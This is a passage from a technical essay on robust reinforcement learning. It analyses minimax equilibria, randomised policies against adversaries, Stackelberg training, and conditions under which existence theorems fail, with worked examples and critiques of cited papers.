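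We can avoid this problem by applying the minimax theorem in each state separately. With future values held at v\*, the payoff Σₐ π(a)G(s, a, pₐ) is linear in the action probabilities for a fixed block, and linear in the block for fixed action probabilities. If P(s) is convex and compact, this one-step game has a saddle point. Its value is v\*(s), by the robust Bellman equation.

Let π\* be the policy in which the protagonist plays its part of this saddle point in every state, and let P\* be the transition rule in which the adversary does the same. P\* is allowed because an s-rectangular set permits any combination of blocks across states.

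Against π\*, every allowed transition rule gives

expected reward now + γ × expected v\*(next state) ≥ v\*(current state).

We can apply the same inequality to v\* at the next state, then at the state after that, and so on. After k steps, the expected discounted reward so far plus γᵏ times the expected value of v\* at the state reached is at least v\* at the starting state. The γᵏ term vanishes as k grows, so π\* guarantees at least v\* at the starting state. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that no policy can earn more than v\* against P\*. So π\* and P\* are a saddle point of the full process.

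This proof still holds if the adversary changes the transition rule during an episode, so the adversary gains nothing by doing so, even with full memory of the episode so far. Memory doesn't help the protagonist either, because P\* limits every history-dependent policy to v\*. The same limit applies to every policy in a mixture, so no mixture can guarantee more than π\*. The pair (π\*, P\*) is also optimal from every starting state.

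Grand-Clément gives another proof based on Kakutani's theorem, which needs each side's set of best replies to be convex. In the example with stopping and continuing, both deterministic policies are optimal from the start but their average is not, so the set of policies that are optimal from the start is not convex. Grand-Clément therefore keeps only replies that are optimal from every starting state. This excludes the policy that would play the bad action, and the remaining set is always convex.

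### What the proof assumes

Convexity matters for the one-step game. In Grand-Clément's example with the good and bad states, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not convex, because the adversary has only two transition rules. The best stationary policy guarantees 2.37, while the min-max value is 4.74. If we add every weighted average of the two rules, the adversary can make both actions lead to the good state with probability ½. Every policy then earns 2.37, so the gap between the two values disappears.

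Compactness ensures that the adversary has a worst-case choice. Probabilities are bounded, so the set only has to contain its limits. If it doesn't, the adversary may get arbitrarily close to the worst case without reaching it, and there may be no saddle point. Grand-Clément notes that the protagonist still has an optimal stationary policy if the set is convex and s-rectangular.

It is harder to justify letting the adversary choose independently in each state. A single friction coefficient may affect a robot everywhere, but a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery in one state and sticky in the next. Goyal and Grand-Clement object that rectangular uncertainty sets can be very conservative, and they prove that max-min still equals min-max for one family of sets in which shared factors link the states.

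The protagonist must also be free to choose its action probabilities separately in each state. A table of probabilities allows this, but a neural network usually doesn't, because changing one weight can change the policy in many states. The network may then be unable to represent the saddle point π\*.

### When a deterministic policy is enough

With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can find the worst row for each action without knowing how often the protagonist plays that action. Each action then has a fixed worst-case score, and randomising only averages these scores. The average can't exceed the highest score, so it is optimal for the protagonist to play a single action with that score in each state.

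This also removes the need for convexity. The adversary's choice does not depend on the protagonist's action probabilities, so it can fix all the worst rows in advance without doing any worse. It therefore does not matter which player commits first in the one-step game. The rows do depend on the future values v\*, so there may be no single transition rule that is worst for every policy.

An adversary that chooses a separate reply for each action can do as much as one that sees the action before replying. Grand-Clément shows this exactly by turning the sa-rectangular problem into a game with alternating moves. The protagonist picks action a in state s, and the game moves to an intermediate position (s, a). The adversary then picks the distribution of the next state. Each original step now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move becomes √γ.

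An s-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. The adversary commits to a block of rows before it sees the action, and a block that is bad for one action may be good for another. Randomising helps, as in matching pennies, because the adversary cannot choose a block to counter an action it hasn't seen. The protagonist may need to randomise over only a few actions, since Grand-Clément proves that the number it needs in each state is at most one more than the number of dimensions in which the adversary can vary the block.

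### An example where the protagonist must randomise

Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and discount factor γ = ½. State s₁ is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2. In the starting state s₀, the protagonist chooses between actions a₁ and a₂, and the adversary chooses a number p between 0 and 1. Action a₁ leads to s₁ with probability p, and a₂ leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the process stays in s₀. The reward in s₀ is 1 for leaving by a₂ and 0 in all other cases. Raising one action's probability of leaving lowers the other's, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

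Suppose the protagonist plays a₁ with probability x on every visit to s₀. The expected return is

v(x, p) = 2[xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

For a fixed x, the worst case of this over p is always at p = 0 or p = 1. If the protagonist always plays a₁, the adversary traps it in s₀ by setting p = 0. If it always plays a₂, setting p = 1 does the same, so both deterministic policies guarantee 0.

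For a general x, the returns at p = 0 and p = 1 are

4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x).

As x rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The guaranteed return is 2 − 2/√3, or about 0.845.

Solving from the adversary's side gives the same return. Against a fixed p, the protagonist has a deterministic best reply, as in any ordinary decision process. Always playing a₁ earns 2p/(1 + p), and always playing a₂ earns 4(1 − p)/(2 − p). The adversary minimises the larger of these returns by setting them equal, which again gives √3 − 1 and a return of 0.845.

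The robust Bellman equation leads there too. If v is the value of s₀, the one-step game has these payoffs:

| | p = 1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | v/2 |
| a₂ | v/2 | 2 |

For values of v near the solution, the optimal mix gives the two columns equal expected values, and the value of the game is (8 − v²)/(12 − 4v). Setting this equal to v gives 3v² − 12v + 8 = 0, whose relevant solution is 2 − 2/√3. Robust value iteration starting from v = 0 gives 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844, so four rounds bring it within about 0.001 of the solution. The optimal probability is irrational even though all the inputs are rational, whereas an ordinary decision process with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational probabilities.

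When the adversary plays p = √3 − 1, every policy, deterministic or stochastic, earns 0.845. A standard solver that treats these worst dynamics as the true ones may therefore return "always play a₁" and report 0.845, although this policy guarantees only 0. The robust policy is also a best reply to the worst dynamics, but a solver that looks for any best reply may not find it.

The same problem arises in training when the players take turns switching to a deterministic best reply. If the protagonist plays a₁, the adversary chooses p = 0. The protagonist then switches to a₂, the adversary switches to p = 1, and the protagonist returns to a₁. The players repeat this cycle and never reach the equilibrium.

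The timing of the randomisation also matters. Suppose the protagonist draws one of the two deterministic policies before play and keeps it, choosing "always a₁" with probability ⅔. Its expected return is ⅔ at both p = 0 and p = 1, and higher in between. Mixing those two policies can't guarantee more than ⅔, which is below 0.845. A protagonist that draws the wrong policy stays trapped forever, whereas randomising at every step would give it another chance to leave.

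If the adversary could choose the leaving probabilities of a₁ and a₂ separately, the uncertainty set would be sa-rectangular. The adversary would then set both probabilities to 0, every policy would earn 0, and randomising would no longer help.

### Adversaries that disturb actions

The two action-disturbing adversaries of Tessler and colleagues differ in the same way. Let q(a) be the reward for executing action a in a given state plus the discounted value of what follows. If the adversary replaces the protagonist's action a with its own action b with probability α, the expected one-step payoff is

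(1 − α)q(a) + αq(b).

The worst replacement is the same for every a, so it does not matter whether the adversary sees a first. The one-step value is (1 − α) max q + α min q, and the contraction extends this to the whole process. Deterministic stationary policies therefore suffice against this adversary.

If the adversary instead blends its action into the protagonist's, the payoff is q((1 − α)a + αb). The worst b now depends on a, so the protagonist may need to hide its action by randomising. Under the compactness and continuity conditions that Tessler and colleagues assume, Glicksberg's theorem can supply a mixed equilibrium over actions in each one-step game. The contraction again extends this result to the full game, so max-min equals min-max over stochastic policies.

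In their one-state example with α = 0.1, the coin flip's guarantee falls from 0.81 to 0.64 if the adversary sees the result before choosing. The best single action also guarantees 0.64.

### Games with long-run average reward

The duality proof uses discounting to make the Bellman equation a contraction and to make the value of the distant future vanish. Some tasks, such as running a warehouse, have no natural end, and their designers may care about the long-run average reward per step. In that case, neither part of the proof carries over directly.

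In the example with s₀ and s₁, any policy that plays both actions with positive probability eventually leaves s₀, whatever p the adversary fixes, so its long-run average reward is 1. Always playing a₁ guarantees an average of only 0. The worst-case average reward therefore drops from 1 to 0 when the probability of a₂ reaches zero, whereas the worst-case discounted return falls gradually as that probability shrinks.

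*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) studies equilibria in this setting for games with any number of players. It uses sa-rectangular sets whose rows correspond to joint actions. Each player prepares for the transition rule that is worst for that player, so two players' guaranteed payoffs may not sum to zero even when their rewards do. For example, if the environment alone decides whether player 1 gains 1 from player 2 or loses 1 to player 2, each player's guaranteed payoff is −1. The players can still have a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer follows from the usual equality of max-min and min-max.

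Roch and Wang show that robust games with average reward may have no stationary equilibrium, though they credit Kardeş and colleagues (2011) with proving that one exists for discounted robust games. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two players with opposite rewards. A small change in a player's policy can let the environment send the process into a different group of states, from which it never returns.

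Roch and Wang prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if the uncertainty set is convex and compact and the game is irreducible. A game is irreducible if, under any deterministic joint policy and any allowed transition rule, the process can get from every state to every other. The proof starts with one player's problem while the others keep their policies fixed. Roch and Wang show that the average-reward version of the robust Bellman equation for this problem has a solution, unique up to adding the same constant to every state's value. An earlier published proof that such solutions exist was incorrect. From their own result, they deduce that each player's set of best replies is convex and changes with the other policies in the way Kakutani's theorem requires, so a fixed point exists.

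Roch and Wang also prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under a weaker condition. The process may eventually leave some states for good under every policy. Among the remaining states, each player must have some policy that can get from any one to any other, whatever stationary policies the others use. They also assume that each player's optimal Bellman equation has a unique solution up to a constant. The full set of best replies is harder to describe under this weaker condition, so they apply Kakutani's theorem to a smaller set, the policies that, at every state, choose only actions that are optimal in that equation. Every policy in this set is a best reply, so a fixed point is still a Nash equilibrium.

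## The case for one fixed policy against an adversary that moves second

A Nash equilibrium specifies a strategy for both players, but a designer deploys only the protagonist. The designer needs to know what return the protagonist guarantees, but does not need a stable strategy for the adversary. In robust optimisation, the branch of operations research that plans for the worst case, the adversary is only a way to calculate this guarantee, and the designer picks the policy with the highest worst-case return.

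In game theory, a protagonist that fixes its policy before the adversary moves is the leader in a Stackelberg game. The adversary is the follower, which observes the leader's strategy and picks a best reply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* matches the leader to the outer loop of a training procedure, whose parameters change slowly. A Stackelberg model must normally specify which best reply the follower picks when it has several. In a zero-sum game the choice makes no difference, because all the adversary's best replies give the protagonist the same return.

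### Why a best guaranteed policy exists

Let w(θ) be the guarantee of policy θ, the infimum of J(θ, ω) over all ω. Suppose returns are bounded, the policy set Θ is a compact metric space, and J is upper semicontinuous in θ for each fixed ω, meaning that if θₖ converges to θ, the limit superior of J(θₖ, ω) is at most J(θ, ω). Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous.

The guarantee w is then upper semicontinuous too. For any ω, w(θₖ) ≤ J(θₖ, ω), so

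lim sup w(θₖ) ≤ lim sup J(θₖ, ω) ≤ J(θ, ω).

The left end does not depend on ω, so it is at most the infimum of the right end over ω, which is w(θ).

The rest follows Grand-Clément's argument for finite decision processes. Any sequence of policies whose guarantees approach the supremum of w has a subsequence that converges to some θ\* in Θ. Because w is upper semicontinuous, θ\* attains the supremum and so has the best guarantee of any policy in Θ.

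The proof assumes nothing about the adversary's set, whereas Glicksberg's theorem needs both sets to be compact. For example, let J(θ, ω) = 1/(1 + ωθ²), where −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1 and ω ≥ 0. The guarantee is 1 at θ = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so a best policy exists even though ω is unbounded. This policy is fragile, because any error in θ reduces the guarantee to 0.

If Θ is not compact, there may be no best policy, just as there is no largest number strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a network with unlimited weights may keep raising the probability of a good action toward 1 without reaching it.

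Even when the policy exists, it can be hard to find. Grand-Clément shows that for a general convex, compact uncertainty set, even checking whether a given deterministic policy has a worst-case return below some threshold can be NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route that visits every node of a network exactly once.

### Local solutions

Since global solutions are out of reach for large networks, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed a local version in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*. In their paper the first player minimises. With the roles reversed to match robust training, a pair (θ₀, ω₀) is a local minimax point if there is a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every small enough δ

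min of J(θ, ω′) over ω′ within h(δ) of ω₀ ≤ J(θ₀, ω₀) ≤ J(θ₀, ω)

for every θ within δ of θ₀ and every ω within δ of ω₀. The right inequality makes ω₀ a local best reply. The left one means that no small change of policy helps the protagonist once the adversary has made a small adjustment of its own. A local Nash equilibrium would instead hold the adversary still at ω₀ while the protagonist tries other policies.

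Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that becomes J = θ² − 5θω + ω² when the roles are reversed. The point (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the protagonist could gain by moving θ if the adversary stayed at 0. But the adversary's best reply to θ is ω = 2.5θ, which makes the return −5.25θ². Any move therefore lowers the protagonist's return once the adversary replies, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point. In the interval game with return (θ − ω)², every pair with θ = ω is a local minimax point, although the game has no saddle point in pure strategies.

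The definition also helps explain why many methods update the adversary several times for each update of the protagonist. Jin and colleagues prove that as the ratio of the adversary's step size to the protagonist's grows without limit, the stable end points of gradient training are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

However, a local minimax point may not exist, and the best guaranteed policy may not be part of one. An example from the same paper becomes, with the roles reversed,

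J(θ, ω) = cos ω − 0.2θω, with θ between −1 and 1 and ω between −2π and 2π.

At θ = 0, the adversary has two best replies, π and −π, and the return is −1. The adversary can push the return lower with a reply near π if θ rises, or near −π if θ falls, so θ = 0 gives the highest guaranteed return. But while the adversary stays near π, the protagonist gains by lowering θ, so gradient training against that adversary alone moves θ away from 0. An adversary that plays π and −π with equal probability holds the expected return at −1 for every θ. So even a designer who wants only one policy may have to train it against several adversaries.

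### Stackelberg training in practice

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build the order of play into the learning rule. An ordinary policy gradient asks how the return changes with θ while ω stays fixed. Their protagonist also accounts for the adversary's reaction:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dω\*/dθ)(∂J/∂ω),

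where ω\*(θ) is the adversary's best reply. In a zero-sum game, ∂J/∂ω is zero when the adversary is exactly at a smooth, unconstrained best reply, so the extra term vanishes. It matters when the adversary has not caught up, or when its goal is not simply to minimise J.

Huang and colleagues do change that goal. They argue that a purely hostile adversary tends to create tasks nobody could solve, from which the protagonist learns nothing or learns only extreme caution. Their adversary maximises

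α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (best return possible in that environment).

Training another agent in the same environment gives an estimate of the second term. With α = 1 the game is zero-sum. With α = ½ the adversary maximises the protagonist's regret, which favours environments that are hard for the current policy but solvable. With α = 0 the adversary looks for easy environments.

In one experiment, the protagonist had to merge a car onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 training iterations, a zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter, and the protagonist only drove to the end of the ramp. With α = ½, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and then move immediately to the far one, and it coped better with levels of aggression it had not encountered before. In a simulated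 lunar lander with delayed controls, α = 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust policies, while 0.6 and 1 produced policies that were too cautious.

The highway comparison changed both the adversary's goal and the learning rule, so the effect of treating the designer as leader can't be separated out. A second lander test kept α = ½ and changed only the learning rule, and the Stackelberg update made training steadier. Under the new goal, the policy is trained against regret and is no longer trained to maximize its worst-case return. Neither experiment included a mixture of policies.

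### Whether the adversary sees the draw

Huang and colleagues object to Nash equilibria because a designer chooses first and faces the environment afterwards. This is a fair objection to equilibria between single policies, but it doesn't rule out mixtures, since a designer can also commit first to a distribution and, under the conditions of Glicksberg's theorem, loses nothing by doing so. The disagreement is about what the second mover observes. In their review of leader-follower games, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016, *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*) note that a leader can benefit from randomising when the follower sees the probabilities but not the decision taken.

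Suppose the protagonist draws θ from a distribution p. If the adversary knows p but not θ, it must choose one ω for all the policies that might come up, and the guarantee is

min over ω of E[J(θ, ω)],

where E is the average over draws from p. If the adversary sees θ, it can choose a separate ω for each policy, and the minimum moves inside the average:

E[min over ω of J(θ, ω)] = E[w(θ)] ≤ max over θ of w(θ).

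The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. If the adversary sees which policy was drawn, a mixture therefore can't guarantee more than the best single policy. This is why the fair coin's guarantee in the interval game falls from 1 to 0 when the adversary sees the result.

Randomizing can also leave the designer well below the best single choice if the adversary sees the result of the draw. In an example from Delage and colleagues, a manager must pick one of five projects, each with a low and a high payoff. The two payoffs are nominally equally likely, but the odds may shift against the manager, up to a limit on the total shift across all projects. The best single project guarantees an expected value of \$0.50 million. Drawing among the three most valuable projects with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23% guarantees \$1.48 million, because a shift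 concentrated on one project does no harm when another is drawn.

If a rival controls the shift and learns which project the manager has drawn, it can make the low payoff certain for any of the three. The projects are then worth −\$0.05, −\$0.10 and −\$0.51 million, and the average is −\$0.17 million. If the rival learns the draw with probability ℓ, the mixture guarantees 1.48(1 − ℓ) − 0.17ℓ, which beats the fixed project only while ℓ is below about 59%.

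If the "adversary" stands for an unknown fact, such as a robot's true mass, it can't react to the draw at all, and secrecy costs nothing. Many problems contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) treats a case where only part of the worst case adapts to a randomly drawn solution. For a walking robot, the friction u of the floor might be fixed in advance while an attacker watches the robot and chooses pushes b. The guarantee is then

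min over u of E[min over b of J(θ, u, b)],

which lies between the guarantees for a hidden and a visible draw. Here mixing can hedge against the floor, but not against an attacker who already knows which policy is running.

### A draw that stays in place for months

A randomly drawn policy can start out secret and become known through use. Suppose the designer has 20 policies, each of which fails against a different disturbance and withstands the other 19. The designer draws one at random and deploys it for 100 episodes. An attacker tries a new disturbance each episode until one works, then repeats it. On average, the policy survives 9.5 episodes and fails in the other 90.5. If the designer instead draws again before every episode, the attacker learns nothing useful from earlier episodes, and the designer's policies fail in 5 episodes on average.

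The draw therefore has to change before an attacker can identify it. Security agencies do this. *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) lists Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard among the users of randomised schedules. If an agency draws a new route for a guard each day, an attacker who observes today's route learns little about tomorrow's.

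Redrawing the policy between episodes does not help if the adversary can recognise it within an episode. Glicksberg's theorem can cover this case if the adversary's set Ω includes strategies that remember earlier moves and respond to them, because the value of the game then reflects whatever such an adversary can infer. But if the designer trains only against adversaries that see just the current state, the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that remembers earlier moves.

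An adversary can also find out exactly which policy the designer drew by stealing a copy of the deployed network. If that network is a single stochastic policy, the thief learns its action probabilities but still can't predict the next action without knowing the random numbers. A fixed stochastic policy may therefore keep more of its protection after a leak than a deterministic policy drawn from a mixture.

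### Guarantees on average and for each draw

Even with perfect secrecy, a mixture guarantees only an average payoff. The manager who draws among three projects has a 23% chance of getting the one that can lose \$0.51 million. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, good and bad luck largely cancel out if each robot receives its own draw, but if they all run one shared draw, they do well or badly together.

A designer who must guarantee a minimum return whichever policy is drawn gains nothing from mixing. For a finite mixture, that guarantee is the lowest J(θ, ω) over the policies in the mixture and all ω. Taking the minimum over ω first gives w(θ) for each policy, so the guarantee equals the lowest w(θ) in the mixture, which is at most the highest w(θ) that any single policy achieves.

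Randomising can help a decision-maker who considers more than the worst possible outcome. Delage and colleagues prove that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a few standard conditions and a mild continuity condition, there is some decision problem in which a random choice beats every fixed one. Among the measures they study, the only exception is the one that depends solely on the worst possible outcome.

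Their proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, loses \$1 if a ball of that colour comes out, and wins \$1 otherwise. A fixed choice is certain to lose if all the balls are that colour, whereas a uniformly random choice loses with probability 1/K. Suppose the player cares about the average result in the worst 5% of cases, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. With 20 colours, those cases are all losses, so randomising doesn't help. With 40 they average \$0, and with 100 they average a gain of \$0.60.

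Under the same measure, randomising can be worse than either option alone when the odds are known. Delage and colleagues compare a certain loss of \$1 with a gamble that loses \$2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Over the worst half of cases, each option loses \$1 on average. A coin flip between them loses \$1.25, because its worst half includes all the \$2 losses and the rest are \$1 losses.

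*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that a classifier drawn at random from a set is never less robust than the set's worst member. The same holds for policies, since a mixture's expected return is an average of its members' returns and can't fall below the smallest. Averaging the members' outputs into one deterministic system lacks this guarantee, and the paper constructs two classifiers whose average is less robust than either. In the interval game, averaging −1 and +1 gives 0, a single choice that guarantees nothing.

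### Justifying a random choice

Grand-Clément notes that a randomised treatment policy may be hard to defend to medical practitioners, because a random number generator makes part of the decision. Drawing one complete treatment plan beforehand avoids randomising at each visit, but every patient's treatment then depends on the same draw. Drawing a separate plan for each patient prevents one unlucky draw from affecting everyone, but it means treating similar patients differently for no medical reason.

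Delage and colleagues respond to the general unease about random decisions with examples of institutions that have accepted them. Ancient Athens often chose public officials by lottery, and British Columbia and Ontario used randomly selected citizens' panels to propose changes to electoral rules. These examples show that people can accept a lottery they see as fair, but not that a patient would accept one for choosing a treatment. A hospital facing natural uncertainty also has no opponent, so it doesn't need to make its decisions unpredictable.

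*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues for randomizing instead, using image classification, where attackers do exist. In its model, a suitable mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk than any deterministic classifier. A defender who rules out randomizing therefore accepts a weaker defence, provided the attacker has to commit before the classifier is drawn.

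A designer may also be tempted to ignore the result of the draw. A cautious manager who draws the project that could lose \$0.51 million would prefer to switch to the fixed project that guarantees \$0.50 million. But a manager who always switches is not playing the mixture and loses its guarantee. Delage and colleagues suggest handing the decision to a third party, signing a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announcing the strategy in advance so that the manager's reputation depends on following it. Against an adversary, the announcement can include the probabilities but not the draw, so outsiders can't immediately check that the designer followed the strategy.

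## Whether the existence theorem applies to spaces of policies

Glicksberg's theorem requires compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff. Both conditions are easy to meet when there are finitely many states and actions. A stationary policy is then a finite table of probabilities, and Grand-Clément notes that the set of these tables is compact and that only finitely many of them are deterministic. The conditions take more care to check when policies are neural networks or states are continuous.

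A network with n weights is a point in n-dimensional space, and the distributions over such points form an infinite-dimensional set. The infinite dimension of this set is not a problem for the theorem, because the distributions over a closed and bounded set of weights are compact under weak convergence, as the proof showed. But if a single policy is itself an infinite-dimensional object, such as an arbitrary function on a continuous state space or on histories of unlimited length, a closed and bounded set of policies may not be compact. Even for an ordinary network, the theorem can fail if the weights are unbounded or the return is discontinuous.

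### Unbounded weights

Abraham Wald published the classic counterexample in 1945, and Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) revisit it in *All Games Have Equilibria*. Each player names a positive integer, and the larger number wins. The protagonist receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. For any distribution p the protagonist commits to and any ε > 0, there is an integer N such that p assigns a total probability of at most ε to the integers from N upward. By naming N, the adversary holds the expected payoff to at most −1 + 2ε, so the max-min value is −1. By symmetry, the min-max value is +1. Although the payoffs are bounded and both players may mix freely, the gap between the two values is as large as the payoffs allow.

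*The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) studies games that always end with one player winning and the other losing. It proves that such a game and all the smaller games obtained by deleting strategies from it each have a value if and only if none of them is a copy of the larger-number game.

The same failure occurs with real-valued weights and a smooth return. Let

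J(θ, ω) = tanh(θ − ω),

where θ and ω can be any real numbers. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Against any fixed distribution over θ, the average return tends to −1 as ω grows, so the max-min value is −1 and the min-max value is +1. J is continuous, and even Lipschitz with constant 1. Only compactness is missing.

Kamalaruban and colleagues state the single-policy problem over all of ℝⁿ and ℝᵐ. They then define the mixed problem over sets Θ and Ω for a payoff they call "sufficiently regular", with actions ranging over all of ℝᵈ. This set-up allows a return like tanh(θ − ω), which has no mixed equilibrium when θ and ω are unbounded, so guaranteeing a mixed equilibrium requires further conditions. They remark that restricting θ and ω to lie between −2 and 2 in their small examples has no impact on their conclusion. For the return θ²ω² − θω, the point (0, 0) is still an equilibrium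 without the restriction, because neither player can change the return alone, but other games may lose their equilibrium when the bounds are removed.

Unbounded actions can also make the return unbounded, and then the expected return for a pair of mixed strategies may be undefined. *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) places extra conditions on the payoff for this reason.

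A designer can restore compactness by clipping every weight to between −B and B. In the tanh game, both players then choose B and the value is 0. But if the protagonist's limit is B + 1 and the adversary's is B, the value is tanh 1, or about 0.76, however large B is. The limits guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but in this game they also determine its value. If trained weights end up at their limits, the designer should suspect that the result depends on the limits.

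Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the set of networks is finite and von Neumann's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. But that equilibrium may only reflect the number format. In the larger-number game, each player would name the largest number it can store, which is 65,504 in the standard 16-bit floating-point format and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the 32-bit format. A player with 32 bits would therefore always beat a player with 16.

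### What the DUEL argument establishes

Qiu and colleagues, whose Challenger model writes claims for a Solver model to check, argue that ordinary training practice makes the weight sets compact. They point to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient.

Clipping alone is not enough, because it limits the distance the weights move in one step but not over many steps. The two together do confine the weights if training uses plain gradient steps. With step size η, decay rate λ and clipped gradients of length at most c,

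|θₜ₊₁| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|θₜ| + ηc.

Weights that start within a distance c/λ of zero therefore stay within it. For c = 1 and λ = 0.01, that distance is 100. But this bounds only the weights that training reaches. An equilibrium requires that no player could gain by deviating, and a player might still gain by switching to weights beyond that distance.

A penalty inside the payoff gives a sounder argument. Suppose J always lies between −M and M, and replace it with

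J(θ, ω) − (λ/2)|θ|² + (λ/2)|ω|².

If |θ| exceeds 2√(M/λ), the penalty on θ is more than 2M, which is the most that moving away from θ = 0 could improve J for that player. So θ = 0 does better against every ω, and the same reasoning applies to the adversary. Neither player benefits from choosing weights outside the ball of radius 2√(M/λ), so if J is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium for the whole unbounded game. However, this equilibrium of the penalised game may not be an equilibrium for J itself.

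Qiu and colleagues also say that log-likelihoods are bounded because the vocabulary is finite. But a softmax can make a token's probability as close to zero as the weights allow, so the bound comes from compactness. The gap is small because they assume compactness anyway.

If we grant compactness and continuity, a mixed equilibrium exists, but max-min need not equal min-max for single settings of the weights, as we saw in the interval game. The paper's next proposition nevertheless describes the properties of any equilibrium (θ\*, φ\*) between single settings, for example that the Solver is equally accurate on true and false claims. The paper doesn't prove that such an equilibrium exists, so there may be none for the proposition to describe.

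The DUEL paper also concludes from the existence of an equilibrium that DUEL is a stable framework for learning. But the existence of an equilibrium doesn't imply that training will reach it. In the paper's extended runs, the Solver answered "no" more and more often, and after about 3,000 steps its reward on true claims collapsed towards zero.

### Returns that jump

In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game that has no value even in mixed strategies. Both strategy sets are compact, but the payoff is discontinuous. Khan and colleagues describe the game as a contest over two battlefields. The same payoffs can also describe a robot that falls when its joints give way.

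The robot has one unit of effort and puts x into its first joint and 1 − x into its second. The adversary has one unit of force and puts y on the first joint and 1 − y on the second, which already carries a load of ½. A joint holds if its effort exceeds its load. The first joint therefore holds if y < x, and the second if y > x + ½. The robot stays up if either joint holds, so its payoff is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½,
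- −1 if x < y < x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½.

Suppose the robot commits to a distribution over x. Let a be the probability that x is below ½, and c the probability that x is strictly between ½ and 1. Against y = 1, the robot's expected payoff is a − c. Against a y just below ½, it is 1 − 2a, with an error that vanishes as y approaches ½. The average of these two payoffs, with weight ⅔ on the first and ⅓ on the second, is ⅓ − 2c/3, which is at most ⅓. At least one of these replies therefore keeps the robot's expected payoff at or below ⅓, up to an arbitrarily small error. The robot can guarantee ⅓ by playing x = 0 with probability ⅓ and x = 1 with probability ⅔, so the max-min value is ⅓.

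Now suppose the adversary commits to a distribution over y. The robot can reply with x = 0, an x just below ½, or x = 1, which we weight by 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. As the middle reply approaches ½, the weighted payoff tends to 3/7 if 0 < y ≤ ½ or y = 1, and to 5/7 for every other y. At least one of the three replies therefore earns at least 3/7, or as close to it as we want. The adversary can prevent the robot from earning more than 3/7 by playing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the min-max value is 3/7.

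The gap is 2/21, or about 0.095. In both halves of the argument, the second mover needs a number just below ½ that is closer to ½ than the first mover's numbers, and such a number always exists once the first mover has committed. If neither player could gain more than ε by deviating, the gap would be at most 2ε, so there is no approximate equilibrium with ε below 1/21.

Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) show in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that this failure is fragile. They replace the ½ in the payoff, which is the load on the second joint, with a parameter α. The game has value ½ if α is between ⅓ and ½, and value ⅓ if α is between ½ and 1. A real load would never be exactly ½, so a designer has little reason to fear that the value doesn't exist. The jump in value matters more, because a tiny increase in the load past ½ can cut the robot's guarantee from ½ to ⅓.

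Noise can remove the discontinuity. If the robot's actual effort is x plus a small random error that has a probability density, the chance that a joint holds varies continuously with x and y, so Glicksberg's theorem applies. Crash thresholds therefore threaten the existence of an equilibrium less in noisy simulators than in deterministic ones.

A numerical solution would not reveal the gap, because every finite grid gives a game with a value. Aspect and Ewerhart find a value of 2/5 when the grid has an even number of equal steps and 3/7 when the number is odd, however fine the grid is. With an odd number of steps, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so some ties are missing. If they adjust the payoff to restore those ties, the value can be 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on how they round the threshold. The value 1/2 lies outside the range between the max-min and min-max values of the original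 game.

### What semicontinuity secures

A discontinuous return may still be upper semicontinuous, meaning it never jumps down at a limit, or lower semicontinuous, meaning it never jumps up. If both strategy sets are compact, either property guarantees that the mixed game has a value.

The value of the robot game depends on how exact ties between effort and load are scored, although such ties are physically negligible. If a joint holds at a tie, the payoff is upper semicontinuous. The robot can then put all its effort into the first joint and never fall, so the value is 1. If a joint gives way at a tie, the payoff is lower semicontinuous and the value is 0. In that case, the robot plays x = 0 or x = 1 with equal probability, and the adversary plays y = ½ or y = 1 with equal probability.

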